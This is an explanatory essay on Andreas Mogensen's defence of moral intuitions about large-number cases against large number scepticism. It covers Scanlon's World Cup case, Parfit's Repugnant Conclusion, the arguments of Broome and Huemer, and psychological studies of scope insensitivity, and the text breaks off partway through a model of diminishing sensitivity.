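# Andreas Mogensen's "Against Large Number Scepticism" and reasoning with astronomical stakes

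## What large number scepticism says and what Mogensen defends

Large number scepticism is the view that people should not trust their moral intuitions about cases involving very large numbers of people, because nobody can adequately grasp the numbers. An intuition here is a judgement about a case that seems true on reflection and isn't inferred from a theory. The view matters most in population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. It also matters in debates about aggregation, the adding up of benefits and harms to different people to decide which option is better or whom to help. Several well-known objections to aggregation rest on intuitions about enormous crowds, and large number sceptics would set those intuitions aside. In *Against Large Number Scepticism* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that the case for setting them aside is unconvincing.

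### The World Cup case

A standard example comes from T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other*, in a passage quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006). Jones is in a television station's transmitter room when electrical equipment falls on him. It traps his arm, crushes his hand and keeps giving him agonising shocks. To free him, someone must turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. The station is broadcasting a World Cup match with an hour left. Jones's injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait, but the shocks will continue. Should they rescue him now or after the match?

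Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, interviewed Mogensen in 2022 and put the live audience for a final at perhaps 500 million. If each viewer missed a quarter of an hour, they would lose about 14,000 years of viewing in total, against at most an hour of pain for Jones. Mogensen said that many people still judge that the station should rescue Jones, no matter how many people are watching. This makes it a large-number case, a thought experiment whose verdict is meant to hold whatever the number. Someone who thought that 500 trillion viewers would justify leaving Jones in pain, but 500 million would not, does not share the intuition.

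Not everybody shares this intuition. Bertram doubted that Scanlon's example appeals to any commonly held conviction, and Wiblin told Mogensen that he found the "no number" verdict absurd. Large number scepticism is a different response, because a sceptic may feel as strongly as anyone that we should rescue Jones and still deny that the feeling is good evidence.

### The Repugnant Conclusion and the total view

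Population ethics also has a large-number case. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave the name "the Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Most people find this claim hard to believe.

It follows directly from the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare. Suppose that welfare has a numerical scale on which zero marks a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. World A holds 10 billion people at level 100. World Z holds 10 trillion people at level 0.2. The totals are:

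- World A: 10¹⁰ × 100 = 10¹²
- World Z: 10¹³ × 0.2 = 2 × 10¹²

Z has twice the total welfare of A, so Z is better on the total view, although each life in A is five hundred times as good as each life in Z. More generally, if A has *N* people at a high level *h*, and the lives in Z are at any level *e* above zero, then Z has the larger total once its population exceeds *Nh/e*, which is 5 trillion people in the example. The threshold rises as the quality of life in Z falls, but it is always finite.

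The World Cup case relies on the same arithmetic. If the pleasure of fifteen minutes of football has some positive value and such values add up, the pleasure of enough viewers will outweigh the harm to Jones. Scanlon's case is about what someone ought to do for people who already exist, whereas Parfit's is about which of two outcomes is better when different numbers of people exist in them. But in both, a small quantity multiplied by a huge number is weighed against something grave or splendid, and many people feel that the multiplication leaves something out.

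### The sceptical argument

Philosophers have expressed the sceptical thought in various ways. What follows is a reconstruction of its core, not a quotation from any one of them:

1. The verdict in a large-number case depends on how much the large number of small goods or harms amounts to, so whoever judges the case must grasp the number.
2. Nobody can adequately grasp numbers of that size.
3. A verdict that depends on something the judge cannot grasp is unreliable.
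4. So the intuitive verdict in a large-number case carries little weight.

This is a debunking argument, one for giving up a belief or trusting it less because of how it came about. The label for its proponents, "Large Number Sceptics", comes from Pummer's *Intuitions about large number cases* (2013). Pummer names seven, from J. M. E. McTaggart in 1927 to John Broome and Michael Huemer in the 2000s.

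Pummer's own example is Hangnails for Torture, the claim that for any two-year session of excruciating torture, some large number of mild, minute-long hangnail pains, each in a different person, would be worse. Many people find this plainly false. The sceptic replies that they have not grasped the number. A year contains about 525,000 minutes, so billions of years' worth of hangnail pains would involve more people than anyone can picture. Someone who tries will appreciate how much worse torture feels than a hangnail, but may imagine only hundreds of years of hangnail pain rather than billions. This biases the comparison, because they underestimate the total hangnail pain but not the torture.

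Sceptics use "grasp" to mean an intuitive feel for the size of a number, of the sort most people have for numbers under a thousand. They allow that people can calculate with large numbers and can know which of two is larger. As Pummer points out, a sceptic can also agree that 7 billion hangnail pains are worse than 100 thousand, because that follows from the principle that more pains are worse, other things equal. Sceptics doubt our judgements when other things are not equal and we must weigh a difference in number against a difference in intensity.

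Pummer himself rejects the argument, without disputing that large numbers are beyond imagination. He asks what people would judge if they *could* imagine any number of hangnail pains, and estimates the answer from amounts they can imagine. He compares two years of torture with four years' worth of hangnail pains, then with eight, sixteen and so on up to 128. If some larger amount would be worse than the torture, Pummer reasons, then confidence that the torture is worse should fade as the amount grows. For many people it does not fade, which gives them grounds to think they would reach the same verdict with a better imagination, and so a reason to accept it now.

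How far this works depends on how confidence would fade as the durations grow. Suppose the tipping point is a billion years of hangnails. Going from four years to 128 covers about a ten-millionth of the distance, so any loss of confidence could be too small to notice. But the same increase makes up five of the roughly twenty-eight doublings between four years and a billion, and a steady loss of confidence with each doubling should be noticeable.

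Pummer also considers an extrapolation in the other direction. Suppose 10,000 hangnail pains are worse than one second of torture. Then 20,000 should be worse than two seconds and, if the ratio holds, some 630 billion should be worse than two years. Pummer replies that many people abandon the ratio early, once the torture lasts for minutes or hours. One minute of torture corresponds to 600,000 hangnail pains, little more than a year's worth, which he thinks people can imagine. If he is right, people resist the ratio before the numbers become too large to grasp, so an inability to grasp them cannot fully explain the resistance.

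Defenders of the total view can use the sceptical argument to discount the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer (2008) claims in *In Defence of Repugnance* that four lines of argument support the Repugnant Conclusion, while the opposition rests on a bare appeal to intuition that several distorting factors may have shaped. Someone who meets an apparently valid argument for an incredible conclusion can either accept the conclusion or reject a premise. The stronger the intuition against the conclusion, the more reasonable it is to reject a premise, even an attractive one. If the intuition counts for little, there is much less reason to reject a premise, and the arguments for the total view become much harder to resist.

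The sceptical argument removes a piece of evidence against the Repugnant Conclusion, but it gives the total view no positive support. Some sceptics also suggest that people with a better grasp of large numbers would have the opposite intuition. Our failure to imagine large numbers does not by itself establish that separate claim.

### Mogensen's thesis

Mogensen was a senior research fellow and assistant director at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied how to do the most good and closed in July 2025. He rejects consequentialism, the view that acts are right when they suitably promote the good, but he thinks promoting the good is an important moral reason, alongside rights, promises and personal ties. In an interview, he called himself a "half-hearted nonconsequentialist". He wrote his doctoral thesis on evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics, so he already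 had long practice in assessing the type of argument that large number scepticism makes use of.

According to PhilPeople's index of philosophical publications, the chapter is on pages 311 to 330 of *Ethics and Existence: The Legacy of Derek Parfit*, edited by Jeff McMahan, Timothy Campbell, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Jimmy Goodrich and published by Oxford University Press. It does not seem to have circulated as an institute working paper. The Global Priorities Institute presents *All GPI working papers* as a complete list, and it includes many papers by Mogensen but not this one.

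In the abstract, Mogensen says he replies to arguments by Broome and Huemer and to "more empirically grounded" ones by Joshua Greene and Adam Cureton. He says he also discusses several bodies of psychological evidence about how people respond to numbers. He writes that in each instance the case for large number scepticism "should not convince us".

In the interview, Mogensen said the chapter concludes "merely" that the case for large number scepticism is "as yet inconclusive", not that scepticism is false. He ends the chapter by encouraging more research aimed directly at the question, and he did not rule out that such research would vindicate the sceptics. He thinks their case would be helped most by definitive evidence that people's ability to respond to very large numbers has an inappropriate upper bound. People may judge large-number cases by trying to picture a crowd, or they may be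 able to recognise more abstractly how many individuals are involved and let that guide them. Mogensen regards how much each ability contributes as an empirical question that nobody can yet answer.

So the thesis is about the state of the evidence. It leaves intuitions about large-number cases with whatever weight they had before the sceptics challenged them. How much weight that is, and whether it is enough to defeat the arguments for the total view, are separate questions.

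The intuitions that Mogensen defends against the sceptics often count against multiplying a small benefit by a vast population, or a tiny probability by an enormous prize, and acting on the product. They include the intuitions that no audience is big enough to justify leaving Jones under the equipment, and that no quantity of barely worthwhile lives is better than a flourishing world. If the sceptics' case fails, these intuitions remain available as evidence against the total view and against unlimited aggregation. If it succeeds, an objection to multiplying is removed. Readers might miss this because the paper's title can suggest that Mogensen favours taking large numbers at face value.

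Mogensen does not endorse the verdict about Jones. He told 80,000 Hours that he feels the intuition very strongly but is unsure whether he accepts the view behind it, mainly for reasons to do with risk. Wiblin had objected that people die building stadiums, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes the World Cup wrong. If no amount of enjoyment can outweigh one terrible harm, it is unclear why building the stadiums is permissible.

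A defender of the intuition can answer that each person's claim to protection shrinks with the probability that that particular person will suffer the harm. Mogensen credits a reply along these lines to the philosopher Johann Frick. Jones is certain to suffer, so his claim has its full strength. A builder with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of dying has a claim only one ten-thousandth as strong, and modest benefits to others may compete with it. Mogensen once thought an account like this could succeed, but a conversation with the philosopher Joe Horton persuaded him that it has great difficulty giving plausible answers under risk. These reasons to doubt the verdict about Jones don't depend on anyone's inability to grasp 500 million, so a person can reject the verdict and still agree with Mogensen about large number scepticism.

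### Two other doubts about numbers

Large number scepticism is easily confused with John Taurek's more radical position, which also casts doubt on appeals to numbers. Suppose that a rescuer can save either five people or one other person, and that all six are alike in every relevant way. Taurek held that the rescuer has no duty to save the five and should flip a coin, which gives each person an equal chance. In *Aggregation and two moral methods*, Kamm (2005) re-examines Taurek's and Elizabeth Anscombe's arguments about whether the number of people we can help counts morally at all.

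Taurek would flip a coin to decide whether to save the five, and anyone can grasp five, so his position doesn't depend on the limits of imagination. Large number sceptics, by contrast, usually think that numbers matter a great deal and that our intuitions fail to register how much. The intuition about Jones doesn't commit anyone to Taurek's position either. Mogensen calls the coin flip a minority view even among non-consequentialists, most of whom would save the five. They resist letting many trivial benefits outweigh one grave harm, but they can still favour saving the larger number whenever the harms are of similar size.

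Other critics doubt whether a large number in an argument is correct. Some longtermists, who give great moral importance to effects on the far future, have calculated that reducing the risk of human extinction has astronomical expected value. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replies that such calculations focus on cumulative risk when they should use risk per period, ignore the background risk from other threats, and neglect how populations change over time. He argues that correcting these mistakes substantially lowers the expected value. Better modelling could in principle settle this dispute about estimates. There is nothing to estimate in the World Cup case or the Repugnant Conclusion, because the number is stipulated.

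## The arguments of John Broome and Michael Huemer

Sceptics need to show that large numbers mislead people. Broome (2004), in *Weighing Lives*, draws an analogy with engineering. Early bridge-builders could judge a log by eye because they had long experience of wood and stone. When people began to span broad rivers with steel and concrete, their intuition failed them and they had to calculate. The cables of a suspension bridge still look too slender to hold it up. Broome argues that people likewise form their moral intuitions by dealing with the few people they meet in everyday life. Tens of billions of people are "beyond intuition", even for the best philosophers, so anyone making decisions on that scale has to rely on theory.

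Broome himself says the analogy is limited, because a bridge falls down if its engineer miscalculates, but a mistaken moral theory never fails so visibly. Only more theory can reveal the mistake, so he concludes that moral theorists must be exceptionally careful. The lack of visible failures also makes it harder to choose a theory. Huemer discusses some theories that approximate the total view for small populations and rank worlds roughly by average welfare for large ones. Such a theory could agree with the total view in everyday cases and contradict it in cases involving billions of people. If we disregard intuitions about cases that large, we can choose between the two only by the appeal of general principles.

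### Evolution and the age of the Earth

Broome also gives an example of people misjudging a large number. As Mogensen described it to 80,000 Hours, many people think natural selection could never have turned self-replicating RNA into conscious, rational beings. Broome's explanation is that they fail to grasp how much time it had. This would be a close precedent for what sceptics say about the World Cup case. People wrongly feel sure that no amount of time would be enough, so perhaps they are also wrong to feel sure that no audience would be big enough.

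Mogensen told 80,000 Hours that he did not recall Broome citing any evidence for this explanation. He also thinks history counts against it. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin's estimates of the Earth's age caused a well-known controversy because they seemed too low for Darwin's theory to work. Many creationists still treat the age of the Earth as pivotal. But people who thought no length of time would be enough for evolution would have no reason to care whether the planet was 10,000 or 4.5 billion years old.

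This reply has some weak points. Someone who reads Genesis literally has a religious reason to insist on a young Earth, whatever he thinks natural selection could do with more time. The dispute over Kelvin's figures shows that scientists knew the number mattered, but they could know this by calculating, which sceptics agree people can do. Still, Broome is the one proposing a psychological explanation, and it has obvious rivals. People may resist the theory because of their religion, or because they don't understand how selection accumulates small changes. Without evidence favouring his explanation over these, the example gives sceptics little support.

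### Huemer's astronomer

Huemer uses a joke to argue that all large quantities feel much the same when we imagine them. An astronomer tells an audience that the Sun will burn out in five billion years. One listener becomes extremely agitated until the astronomer repeats the figure, then sighs with relief because he had thought it was five *million*. His relief is funny because the two figures feel alike to most of us. Huemer adds that most people would be hardly more excited by the promise of a billion years of some pleasure than by a million, though they know a billion is a thousand times as many.

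Huemer then applies this to the Repugnant Conclusion. When people imagine a small flourishing world and a vast drab one, their feelings depend heavily on how well each person lives, but only weakly on the size of the population once it passes a fairly low level. Yet size is the main advantage that defenders of the Repugnant Conclusion claim for the vast world. People would therefore tend to prefer the flourishing world whether or not size matters morally, so he infers that their preference cannot settle the question.

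Mogensen thinks the joke depends on our attitudes to time. He told 80,000 Hours that people may discount the distant future until it hardly matters, or they may care about all times equally. In both cases they would react to the two dates in much the same way, so a listener who dreads one but is unconcerned by the other seems strange. Even at a discount rate of 0.001 per cent a year, an event five million years away has less than a billionth of a billionth of the importance it would have today. The promise of extra pleasure also involves vast stretches of time, so Mogensen's explanation could cover that example too.

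Mogensen's chapter separates numbers from time by using the same figures in a different case, in which the United States and China are certain to go to war this century. Mogensen said he would be far more worried to learn that the war would kill 5 billion people than that it would kill 5 million, and he would be surprised if anyone found this odd. Wiblin objected that people might react differently out of self-interest, since the larger war would give him about a two-in-three chance of dying, compared with two in three thousand for the smaller one.

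We can remove that motive by supposing that the war took place long ago on another planet. Most people would presumably still think it far worse if it had killed 5 billion. But 5 billion people are most of humanity, so the judgement may be a response to the fraction killed, or to the collapse of civilisation, more than to the number. A cleaner test would place both wars in a population of many trillions, where either death toll would be a tiny fraction. It is less obvious that the thousandfold difference would have the same impact there.

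The war case shows that people distinguish "million" from "billion" in at least some settings, which is enough to make the joke poor evidence. But it doesn't show that their concern rises in proportion to the number, and Huemer's account of why people prefer the flourishing world requires only that their concern rises too slowly.

Huemer has a better test elsewhere in his paper, which keeps the same type of comparison but shrinks the amounts. Some philosophers think that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as fifty years of ecstasy. Huemer asks about one second of ecstasy instead, and finds that a thousand years of mild pleasure seems better. At that rate, about 1.6 trillion years of mild pleasure would match fifty years of ecstasy, and he thinks people reject the trade because they can't grasp such a period. His opponents could reply, as Pummer does in the parallel case of torture and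 hangnails, that they would abandon the exchange rate well before the numbers became unimaginable.

### Other reasons to distrust the intuition

Huemer makes three further charges against the intuition that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. One is egoistic bias, since people may ask themselves which world they would rather live in, and that question leaves out how many others get to live. Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, adds that anyone who asks it should remember how unlikely they would be to exist in the smaller world.

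Huemer also doubts that people can tell a slightly good life from a slightly bad one. A life of uniform mild pleasure sounds boring and meaningless, so people may react badly to it even when they are told that it is worth living. This problem affects the Repugnant Conclusion much more than the World Cup case, since football fans clearly enjoy fifteen minutes of a final.

Finally, he argues that people underestimate how small quantities build up. He cites a finding that people are more willing to wear seatbelts when they hear the lifetime risk of injury than when they hear the risk per trip. He also imagines folding a sheet of paper, a thousandth of an inch thick, fifty times. Most people guess that the result would be less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick. The folded paper is a poor analogy because its thickness doubles with each fold, whereas each extra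 viewer or barely worthwhile life adds the same small amount as the one before. The seatbelt example is closer, because the risks of separate trips roughly add up.

Tännsjö accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and uses Broome's point about large numbers, but he also argues that people's repugnance has other sources, such as the thought of losing the best things in life. He imagines one world of ten billion blue whales, always well fed and free of worry, who each accumulate 1,000 units of happiness, and another of billions upon billions of ordinary people whose joys outweigh their sorrows by a single unit each. Tännsjö doubts that people would still find it repugnant to rank the world of people higher. If the repugnance disappears, failing to grasp large numbers can't be enough to cause it, because the numbers in this example are just as large. The example would then help defend the Repugnant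 Conclusion but weaken large number scepticism.

### The positive case for the Repugnant Conclusion

Huemer's positive arguments don't depend on discrediting anyone's intuition about large numbers. The Benign Addition Argument, which he adapts from Parfit, compares three worlds:

- World A: 1 million people at welfare level 100.
- World A+: the same people at level 101, plus 99 million others at level 1.
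- World Z: the same 100 million people as in A+, all at level 3.

A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the additional people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because total welfare rises from 200 million to 300 million, the average rises from 2 to 3, and the inequality disappears. If both comparisons are correct and "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A. With other figures, the same steps lead to lives with welfare as close to zero as we like. Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion must therefore deny one of the two comparisons or deny that "better than" is transitive.

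In another argument, Huemer claims that ten minutes at welfare level 10 are at least as good as five minutes at level 20. For instance, eating a sandwich after watching a music video can be as good as enjoying both at once. He also claims that sharing ten minutes of a benefit between two people is at least as good as giving it all to one. Together these claims imply that doubling a population makes up for halving its average welfare.

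He also argues that worthwhile lives are good and that their total value does not level off towards a limit as their number grows. Money has diminishing value because each extra pound buys less welfare. This explanation can't apply to welfare itself, which isn't used to buy welfare.

Huemer's last argument involves a couple considering a third child. A friend advises against it because the child would make the parents slightly worse off, and this sounds reasonable. Twenty years later, the friend says it would have been better if the third child, Sally, who has a good life, had never been born. This sounds offensive, although it is the same judgement in the past tense. Huemer trusts the later reaction and concludes that a new worthwhile life can compensate for small losses to people who already exist.

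None of these arguments depends on large number scepticism, so people who trust their intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion would still have to decide which premises to give up. But in 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers jointly stated that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Some of them think the conclusion is true, some are unsure, and others think it makes no sense.

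### Support that does not require grasping large numbers

Pummer defends the intuition that two years of torture are worse than any number of hangnail pains by appealing to what people would judge with a better imagination, so his defence doesn't rely on anyone's grasp of large numbers. It relies on the general point that what someone better placed to judge would say can be evidence. Someone at the back of a crowd may not see who wins a race, but if she has good grounds to think that a steward at the finishing line would name the runner in blue, she has a reason to believe that blue won. Pummer treats a version of ourselves with a better imagination as the steward.

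He predicts the steward's verdict from amounts of hangnail pain that people can imagine. Many find that their confidence holds steady across these amounts. To picture sixteen years' worth, we can imagine sixteen people who each have hangnail pain for a year. He suggests that football fans, who know what a full stadium looks like, might be able to picture tens of thousands of years' worth. Putting many pains into each life makes them easier to imagine, and it shouldn't make them seem less bad than giving each pain to a different person.

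Some people may find that their confidence falls slightly as the number grows. Pummer suspects that some of them are instead noticing that more hangnail pain is always worse than less. The total can keep getting worse without ever becoming worse than the torture. He offers nothing to people whose confidence still falls after they consider this.

Pummer also assumes that the intuition is reliable apart from the problem of large numbers. He leaves open whether there are other reasons to distrust it, and how much weight it has against opposing arguments. A reader could accept everything he says about the Repugnant Conclusion and still be persuaded by Huemer's charge of egoistic bias.

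### Extreme trade-offs

Sceptics also face a problem with small numbers. If we divide every population in the Benign Addition Argument by a million, the argument implies that a hundred people at level 3 are better than one person at level 100. Many people may resist this too, even though they can certainly grasp a hundred. In *The Repugnant Conclusion and intuitions about large number cases*, a bachelor's essay from Lund University, Jacobsson (2019) suggests that Broome might have difficulty defending the total view against small-number versions of the Repugnant Conclusion.

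Johan Gustafsson (*Our intuitive grasp of the repugnant conclusion*, 2022) has suggested a fallback. As Jacobsson summarises it, *extreme trade-offs*, rather than large numbers as such, make our intuitions unreliable. An extreme trade-off sets a very large difference in one respect against a very large difference in another, such as quality of life against number of lives, so it can occur in a population of a few hundred.

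Jacobsson objects that Gustafsson needs to explain why our judgements are so systematic, and that this looks difficult for at least one version of the Repugnant Conclusion. The reported intuitions mostly favour the few excellent lives over the many poor ones. If extreme trade-offs overwhelmed people, we might expect some to favour the few and others the many. The egoistic bias that Huemer describes would explain why people err in favour of the few, but then the explanation would no longer rest on extreme trade-offs alone.

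### The continuum fallacy

More recently, Broome has attacked Parfit's Continuum Argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. The argument's premise is that, for any population with good lives, some larger population would be better even though its members are slightly worse off. Repeating this step seems to lead to lives barely worth living. In *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, Broome (2025) shows that this does not follow, because the steps may keep getting smaller. Suppose that welfare falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, then to 56.25, halving the distance to 50 each time. Every population could be better than the one before, yet none would reach level 50, so the series would never get down to lives barely worth living.

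Parfit's premise is that for every population there is some reduction in welfare that greater numbers can outweigh. But his argument needs the stronger claim that there is a single size of reduction that, for every population, greater numbers can outweigh. If that size were one point, 99 steps would lead from a welfare level of 100 to 1. The two claims differ in the order of two phrases, and Broome thinks people can't rely on intuition to notice such a subtle difference. The stronger claim may therefore seem plausible only because people confuse it with the weaker one.

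This removes one route to the Repugnant Conclusion and shows that rejecting the conclusion requires giving up less than Parfit thought. A person can believe that more good lives always make a world better, and that small losses of welfare are sometimes worth accepting for larger numbers, and still hold that no number of barely worthwhile lives is better than a flourishing world. Broome shows that this position requires no vagueness or gaps in the ranking of worlds.

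But he notes that stronger premises, including some versions of utilitarianism, still lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. The Benign Addition Argument avoids the fallacy because it needs only two steps to reach any positive level of welfare. Someone who believes in a floor like the one at level 50 must therefore reject one of Huemer's premises. The paper also shows that distrust of intuition doesn't always favour the total view, since Broome distrusts an intuition that people have used to argue for the Repugnant Conclusion.

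### Refusing to aggregate under risk

Mogensen takes a different objection to the World Cup intuition more seriously than any of the sceptics' arguments about large numbers. The objection is that many ordinary activities, like the stadium-building Wiblin mentioned, will eventually kill someone. Mogensen told 80,000 Hours that Elizabeth Ashford was probably one of the first philosophers to make it prominent. He also gave the example of water fluoridation, which prevents tooth decay but has, very rarely, led to a fatal overdose. Huemer borrows Alastair Norcross's example of speed limits, which governments should lower drastically if no amount of inconvenience outweighs a death. Huemer thinks a society that made every change of this sort would lose nearly all of life's pleasures.

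One could reply that so many prohibitions would together impose a serious burden on each person, perhaps serious enough to be weighed against a death. This may justify rejecting the prohibitions as a group. The reply is less helpful when a city is considering only fluoridation, because going without it would harm each resident only slightly.

Johann Frick's proposal to discount each person's claim by its probability, which Mogensen described to 80,000 Hours, does apply to single decisions. Suppose fluoridation would certainly kill one of a city's million residents, and each resident is equally likely to be the victim. Each resident's claim against fluoridation is then a millionth as strong as a claim against certain death, and a modest but reliable benefit to their teeth could outweigh it. On this view, it matters morally whether we can identify the victim in advance.

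Wiblin asked what would happen if prediction improved. If a forecaster could name the resident who will die, but nobody could use the warning to save him, the resident's claim would regain its full strength and fluoridation would become wrong, even though its effects would be exactly the same. Officials who did not know the name could still approve the scheme, but they would know that hearing *any* name would require them to condemn it. If they rejected it now for that reason, they would also have to reject most of the ordinary risks that Frick's proposal was meant to permit.

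Joe Horton persuaded Mogensen that such views have problems with risk. Mogensen told 80,000 Hours that problems with risk and demandingness are "excellent reasons to query this intuition".

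## The psychological evidence about large numbers

Broome and Huemer rely mostly on analogies and imagined cases, but other sceptics appeal to experiments. Mogensen lists four relevant bodies of evidence in his abstract, on what people will pay for public goods, how they react to rising numbers of deaths, how the brain represents number, and why one victim can move people more than a group. To support large number scepticism, a finding should show that people go wrong about large numbers in particular, and in a way that would affect judgements about cases like Jones and the World Cup.

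### Greene and Cureton

Mogensen attributes the more empirical arguments to Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, and Adam Cureton. Pummer cites a 2001 conference talk by Greene about the Repugnant Conclusion and Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give its users a maximally happy but illusory life. Pummer also cites a 2009 conference talk by Cureton called "Moral intuitions about large numbers".

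*Intuitions about declining marginal utility* (Greene and Baron, 2001) contains an example of the type of explanation Greene favours. Participants judged distributions of money or life expectancy, and an extra amount made less difference to their judgements at the top of the scale than at the bottom. This makes sense for money, which does less for people who already have plenty. But participants also rated how good each outcome was for the individual, and then judged distributions described by those ratings. They discounted the high end again, as if well-being itself did less good to people who were already well off. Greene and Baron call this the overextension of a reasonable rule of thumb, and suggest that it may account for one classic objection to utilitarianism.

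This mistake would not explain the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion. People who make it give too little weight to very high levels of welfare, which are the main attraction of the small flourishing world. They should therefore find the vast drab world more appealing than it deserves. Sceptics need evidence that people make a similar mistake about numbers of people, so that each additional life seems to matter less than the one before.

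Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, argue more broadly that psychology can cast doubt on some intuitive objections to utilitarianism, although it can't prove utilitarianism right. Their main example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone drops a large man from a footbridge into its path. In one study, 59 per cent approved of hitting a switch to drop him through a trapdoor, but only 31 per cent approved of pushing him by hand. Almost nobody thinks that the difference between using a switch and pushing him matters morally, so it seems to be distorting people's judgements.

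Large number sceptics instead have to show that people fail to respond to a factor that does matter. This is harder, because their opponents deny that the size of the audience matters in the way sceptics assume. If an experiment found that people's concern for Jones stayed the same as the audience grew, sceptics would conclude that people had failed to grasp the numbers, while critics of aggregation would consider the response correct.

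### Paying to save birds

People show scope insensitivity when their valuations don't rise appropriately with the size of the good at stake. The most famous example comes from contingent valuation, a method that uses surveys to put monetary values on goods without a market price. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, Exxon expected officials to use such a survey to claim damages and hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to examine the method. Kevin Boyle, a team member, later wrote that Exxon did not influence how the team conducted its studies.

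Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, told respondents about migratory waterfowl that die in uncovered ponds of waste oil. They asked how much each household would agree to pay at most every year, through higher prices, to cover the ponds with wire nets. Each respondent received one of three versions at random, each with a different number of deaths and a rough statement of what share that was of the region's 8.5 million birds.

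| Birds saved each year | Share of the population, as described | Respondents | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1 per cent | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | less than 1 per cent | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | about 2 per cent | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The researchers found no statistically significant differences between the groups. Individual answers varied widely, but not enough to hide a large effect. The reported standard deviations give a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of minus $21 to plus $37 for the difference between the top and bottom rows, so saving a hundred times as many birds probably raised the average payment by less than half.

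We should not expect payments to rise a hundredfold, since few households could spend $8,000 a year on pond covers. But limited budgets don't seem to be the main reason people are insensitive to quantity. In eleven experiments, reported in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, Baron and Greene (1996) generally found evidence against this explanation. They also found evidence against the ideas that people treat the payment as a charitable contribution or pay for a warm glow. They favour prominence as the explanation, roughly the tendency for a good's most important feature to dominate people's judgement of it. Prominence could make people neglect small quantities as well as large ones.

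Mogensen pointed out to 80,000 Hours that the respondents also saw percentages, which were small numbers. They may have cared mainly about what share of the bird population would survive. Desvousges and colleagues included percentages partly because people in earlier focus groups had often worked them out for themselves, which makes this explanation more plausible.

Still, the actual shares were about 0.02, 0.2 and 2.4 per cent, so they also rose about a hundredfold. Concern for the share could justify nearly equal payments only if all three shares were too small to matter much. The wording may have encouraged that impression, because "much less than 1 per cent" and "less than 1 per cent" don't show that the second share was ten times the first. Wiblin suggested that people may be just as bad at judging tiny fractions as huge numbers. Mogensen replied that one and two per cent are not especially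 small numbers. He added that a pack of cards is one pack but also 52 cards, so we need to know which way of counting people consider morally important.

A study by Peter Diamond and colleagues avoids some of this difficulty. It asked people about protecting one, two or three of 57 wilderness areas in Colorado, Idaho, Montana and Wyoming. According to Mogensen, they were willing to pay about the same amount however many areas were protected. These numbers are easy to grasp, although the areas also contain a great many acres. If people are insensitive to scope even with numbers this small, the bird study gives little reason to blame large numbers for the insensitivity.

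A sceptic could respond by distrusting judgements about quantity in general, not only those about large numbers. Wiblin told Mogensen that he was still a large number sceptic and that by "large" he meant "two or more". But this distrust would extend to many judgements that sceptics rely on, such as the judgement that saving five people is better than saving one.

### Separate and joint evaluation

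Each participant in the bird study saw only one of the three numbers. Psychologists call this separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, people judge the options side by side. Mogensen told 80,000 Hours that the dramatic examples of scope insensitivity come from separate evaluation and that the effect does not appear when people can compare the options. A person asked only about 20,000 birds has little to compare that number with. The World Cup case and the Repugnant Conclusion present both options together, so we can't assume that the same failure affects our judgements about them.

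This reply seems right about the bird study, but it doesn't show that joint evaluation solves the sceptics' problem. When people see 2,000 and 200,000 birds together, the options differ only in number, so it is obvious which is better. As Pummer explains, sceptics don't dispute such judgements. The World Cup case weighs the number of viewers against the severity of Jones's pain. It compares Jones with an audience of 500 million, but it doesn't compare that audience with one of 500 trillion. Someone who considers only one audience may have as little feel for its size as the study's respondents had for the number of birds.

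There is also evidence that people make mistakes about numbers in joint evaluation. *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* describes research by Bartels (2006) on people's tendency to focus on the proportion of a group they can save. For example, someone might prefer saving 90 people out of 100 to saving 100 out of 1,000. Bartels found this tendency even when people saw the options together and could tell that it led them to save fewer lives. When asked afterwards, they recognised that this was wrong, but their choices had not reflected this.

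So joint evaluation does not guarantee good judgement. However, a focus on proportions can mislead people even about groups of a few hundred, and it does not obviously apply to the Repugnant Conclusion, where nobody is rescuing part of a larger group.

### Rising numbers of lives

According to Caviola and Greene, people feel much the same about saving a thousand lives as about saving ten. They cite the bird study, which measured payments for waterfowl. Diminishing sensitivity to human lives is a more modest claim. It means that each additional death adds less to people's reaction than the one before, so the step from no deaths to one seems bigger than the step from 1,000 to 1,001.

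A simple model shows how much this could explain. Suppose the felt importance of *n* equal benefits is *nᵃ*. Felt importance rises in proportion to the number if *a* is 1, but if *a* is ½, a hundred times as many benefits feel only ten times as important. Suppose also that a million viewers' enjoyment would in fact just outweigh Jones's pain. Someone with *a* = ½ who correctly judges Jones's pain and a single viewer's enjoyment would feel that the enjoyment outweighs the pain only once the audience reached a trillion.

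This person sets the threshold far too high, but still has a threshold, because the curve keeps rising, however slowly. Diminishing sensitivity of this kind therefore does not predict the verdict that *no* audience could be big enough. That verdict would follow if felt importance had a ceiling, as in the formula *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *k* is a positive constant, which approaches 1 as *n* grows but never reaches it.

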